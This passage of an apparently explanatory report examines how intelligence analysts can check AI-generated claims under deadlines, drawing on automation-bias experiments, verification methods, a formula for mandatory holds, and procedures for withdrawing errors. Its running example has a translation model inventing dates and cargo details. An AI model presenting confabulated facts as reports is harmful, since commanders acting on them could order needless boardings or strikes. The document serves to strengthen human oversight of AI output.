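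The same researchers ran a separate experiment with 159 people, in which the clock appeared in some five-minute blocks and not in others. Once people had worked against the clock, they kept working in much the same way after it was gone. If analysts do the same, a crisis in the morning could lead to careless checks during a quiet afternoon.

### How far can volunteers stand in for analysts?

The largest of these experiments gave a military task to members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with moderate experience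 and 16 per cent among those with the most.

These figures include switches to right answers, so they do not measure automation bias alone. People switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had more obscured pictures as well as tighter time limits, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to time.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair substitute for military staff because fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification and nobody yet had decades of experience with AI. A later study only partly supports this. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0 per cent of the time and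 the cadets 3.9 per cent. The rates were about 18 and 8 per cent when counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

It is unclear how much of the gap between the public and the cadets comes from training. In practice rounds the cadets got 77 per cent right, while the public got 52 per cent, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the adjustment, but the two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets knew more about AI. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

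The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in roughly 45 per cent of rounds. This is weak evidence of distrust, because the researchers counted everyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice, apparently including people whose first answer already agreed with the AI.

Trained staff can also be too reluctant to accept a machine's advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. They were averse to the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but explanations made them less so. Shereshevsky (2026) appears to describe the same research in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. In that account, participants approved strikes more readily on information from a human officer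 than from the system, but this difference disappeared when they received more detail.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't approve whatever a machine recommends. But a preference for human information does not show that they would notice a false claim. More detail made them more willing to act, and a model can invent detail. In the ship case, the report reached commanders in the standard format, so they may not have known there was machine advice to distrust.

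In an Australian Army Research Centre project, researchers observed participants' decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations, rather than only asking for their opinions. The findings suggest that people may not always consider a decision aid's information at all.

Analysts differ from all these groups. They know their subject and can telephone a colleague, which should help. But the aircraft were visible on the screen and the puzzles had definite answers, whereas an analyst may be unable to see the evidence. The machines in the experiments were also wrong far more often than the 2 per cent in the workload example. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with those whose accuracy varied. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to an intelligence service, where the rate of accepted errors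 could be higher or lower.

### What happens to each method in a rush

The experiments measured how people use advice. The effect of a deadline on the older methods is more inferred than measured, but their weak points are easy to see. Failures are most dangerous when the report still looks complete.

Grading can fail when time is short because an officer can type "B2" in a second without looking at the clerk's record, and readers cannot tell. American officers already used B2 for most of the reports they graded in the 1968 exercises, so a deadline would probably strengthen that habit. Software can copy the grade that the collecting agency gave the document. If the officer has no time to judge the claim, it is more honest to leave that grade blank than to guess.

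**Citations.** An analyst with 20 minutes to check 200 cited claims has six seconds for each. That is long enough to see that a citation exists, but usually too short to open it, find the passage and read it. Checking citations is more reliable under time pressure if the passage already appears beside the claim, because the analyst can quickly see when one is missing.

**Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).** At a minute per rating, an ACH table with 12 items of evidence and four explanations takes 48 minutes, so people will skip it or let a model fill it in. The Cipher Brief argues that AI can now test rival explanations at scale, which would remove much of the labour, but someone would still need to check the facts in the table. In ten minutes, an analyst can still ask which single item would change the conclusion if it were false, then look for that item's source.

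Corroboration can fail when time is short because a new satellite photograph may take hours to arrive, while a second model answers in seconds. The two can look alike in a hurried report, since the analyst can cite either as another system that supports the claim. But a second model's agreement is weak support, and a second run of the same model adds even less. An analyst who has no time to find independent support should write "one source".

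**Caveats** are the last to be dropped, often after the analysts have finished. "A model's reading of the manifest, which nobody has checked, suggests pumps suitable for enriching uranium" becomes "Ship carrying enrichment pumps" on a slide. The doubts in the hurried 2002 estimate on Iraq were lost in a similar way. The Cipher Brief warns that very polished visuals can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports. A commander's map has no room for a paragraph about the translation model, but a question mark beside the red ship can show that the report is uncertain.

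Work that software does in the background suffers least, because a system can save prompts, record the model's version and ask each question twice while the analysts are busy, though somebody still has to read the results. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that in a real crisis leaders may have no time to question how AI shaped the intelligence before them. A decision to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack might leave only minutes. Shanahan wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments behind nuclear options. That requirement would have to be in place before the crisis starts.

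### The case for acting without a check

Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, regarded analysis that arrives too late for the decision as useless, according to The Cipher Brief. If a model reads an intercepted message and warns that rockets will hit a patrol in five minutes, an officer who spends four minutes looking for the original message may get the patrol killed.

The experiments give this argument some support. Under Shaw and Nave's time limit, frequent users got 71 per cent right when the chatbot was right, while people without it got 33 per cent. If the chatbot were right 98 per cent of the time, those figures would imply about 70 per cent accuracy overall, even though people did very badly when it was wrong. In the alien puzzles, people working against the clock scored 74 per cent with immediate AI advice and 51 per cent without any. Refusing to use unchecked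 output would have made both groups less accurate.

Operators can also cause deaths by rejecting correct machine output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure in 2003, when errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The usual practice was to defer to the automated settings.

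The argument for speed is weak because an average counts every error equally. A wrong answer about a ship's cargo could send armed men aboard, but it lowers the average no more than a wrong answer about an alien's medicine. The amount of checking should depend on the consequences of a false claim as well as on how often the model is wrong.

### Spending the hour on the claims that matter

Suppose only 60 of the 2,000 claims could change what the commander does. Five analysts can check all 60 in 48 minutes. On average, 1.2 of the 60 will be confabulations, and careful checks will find them. If the analysts instead check as many of the detector's 228 flagged claims as they can, they will find 10 or 11 confabulations in the whole file but, on average, only 0.3 of the 1.2 that could affect the commander's decision. Most of the confabulations they find will concern minor details, such as the colour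 of a lorry.

To choose the 60, an analyst can ask what the commander would do differently if a sentence were false. This is hard because analysts don't always know what commanders are planning. A date such as 9 March may look trivial until somebody matches it with a satellite photograph. The unit that plans to act should therefore tell the analysts which claims its plan depends on. A claim that passed as background should be checked again when somebody wants to base a decision on it.

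### When to stop and look

A mandatory hold requires someone to check the main claim before an action that nobody can undo. The check is worth the wait when:

p × d × H > (1 − p) × D

Here p is the chance that the claim is false, and d is the chance that the check would reveal this. H is the harm from acting on a false claim, and D is the harm from delay if the claim is true. For simplicity, we assume the check never rejects a true claim.

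A short delay does little harm when a navy can follow the ship, because a cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers only about 28 kilometres in an hour. If boarding the ship by mistake would be 50 times as harmful as an hour's delay, and the check reveals 80 per cent of errors, the hold is worthwhile when there is more than about a 2.4 per cent chance that the claim is false. The base rate in the workload example is slightly below that threshold, but about 14 per cent of the claims its detector flags are false, so any flagged claim would justify the hold.

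For the patrol, by contrast, a delayed warning does more harm than a false one. If taking cover for nothing is a tenth as harmful as a delayed warning, waiting makes sense only if the warning has more than a 93 per cent chance of being false. The officer should send it at once and check it afterwards. The weights in both examples are invented, and people will disagree about them, but a unit can settle those disagreements before an emergency.

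A hold needs a specific task. For the ship, someone would have to find the manifest or intercept that mentions nuclear components and show it to a specialist. Waiting an hour without doing this would only postpone the mistake. A commander may sometimes need to waive the hold, but should have to record who waived it and why.

Holds will come under pressure as a war goes on. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* quotes a former senior military official as saying that after about two weeks forces have worked through their prepared targets and start demanding new ones. Shereshevsky gives the example of people finding 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system generating 50 in a day. If each of those 50 needed half an hour of checking, the checks would take 25 hours of work a day. Unless the force assigned more checkers or struck fewer targets, the hold would soon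 become a formality.

### A second person who starts from the original

Adding a colleague helps less if both people read the same model's answer. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes a study of flight crews who received wrong automated cues. They followed wrong cues more often than crews with a paper checklist, and the automation also led them to talk less with one another before deciding, when discussion might have exposed the error.

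The second person should therefore get the original item and read it before seeing the model's conclusion. For the *Halcyon Reach*, that means opening the manifest, writing down what the crates contain, and only then looking at the claim about uranium. Swaroop and colleagues' results support this order. Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice copied fewer of its poor recommendations, but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. Their overall accuracy was about the same, so the main benefit came when the AI was wrong.

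The second person can also be told to attack the claim. In an experiment with 156 people on intelligence tasks, adversarial questioning raised accuracy by 13 percentage points over a control group, more than either of the other two aids tested. A tired colleague from the same shift is not ideal for this role, since people in the alien experiment kept their hurried habits.

Practice with quick feedback may help people check AI outputs. In Shaw and Nave's last experiment, 238 of 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong. An analyst seldom learns so quickly whether a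 report was true, but a supervisor could add known false claims to the review queue and reveal them at the end of the shift. The supervisor would have to make sure that none of these claims was distributed outside the office.

### Labels that readers notice

If the team checks 75 of 2,000 claims, accurate labeling would put "unverified" on the other 1,925, and readers would soon ignore the label. It will be more useful on the few claims behind a decision, particularly if it explains the problem, as in "No source passage found" or "Only the translation checked, not the recording". The warning should be part of the sentence, so that anyone who copies the claim into a slide has to delete it deliberately.

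The aircraft experiments offer indirect evidence about who would pay attention to labels. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time after advice from a tested adviser and 4.6 per cent after advice from an untested one. The comparable members of the public changed theirs 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of the time. Labels may work much better on readers who have learned what they mean. But the descriptions applied to the adviser as a whole, and a label on a single claim might have a different effect.

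### Calling an error back

Some claims that a model made up will get through any hurried check, and the agency then has to notify everyone who received them. A notice about a model's error has to appear on the original item and on every later product that used it, which the fabrication notice before the Iraq war did not. If the provenance links exist, software can find those products in seconds.

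Suppose an analyst discovers that the translation model invented the date of 9 March. The software finds the one database row, three summaries and two briefings that contain the date, marks it as withdrawn in all six, and alerts everyone who opened them. The notice should withdraw only the date, because the clerk did report fourteen crates and withdrawing the whole report would remove that genuine claim too.

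The analyst should also search for similar errors, because a model can repeat a fault across many documents. If this version of the translation model inserts dates that are not in the recordings, other informants' reports may have the same problem. One such error could justify rechecking every date the model produced that week, starting with those used to plan operations that have not yet begun.

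An automatic notice that a claim has been withdrawn cannot correct what people have already repeated in conversation or copied by hand, and an officer in the middle of an operation may not open a message. When a withdrawn claim supports an action already under way, a duty officer should telephone the commander and keep trying until someone confirms that the commander knows.
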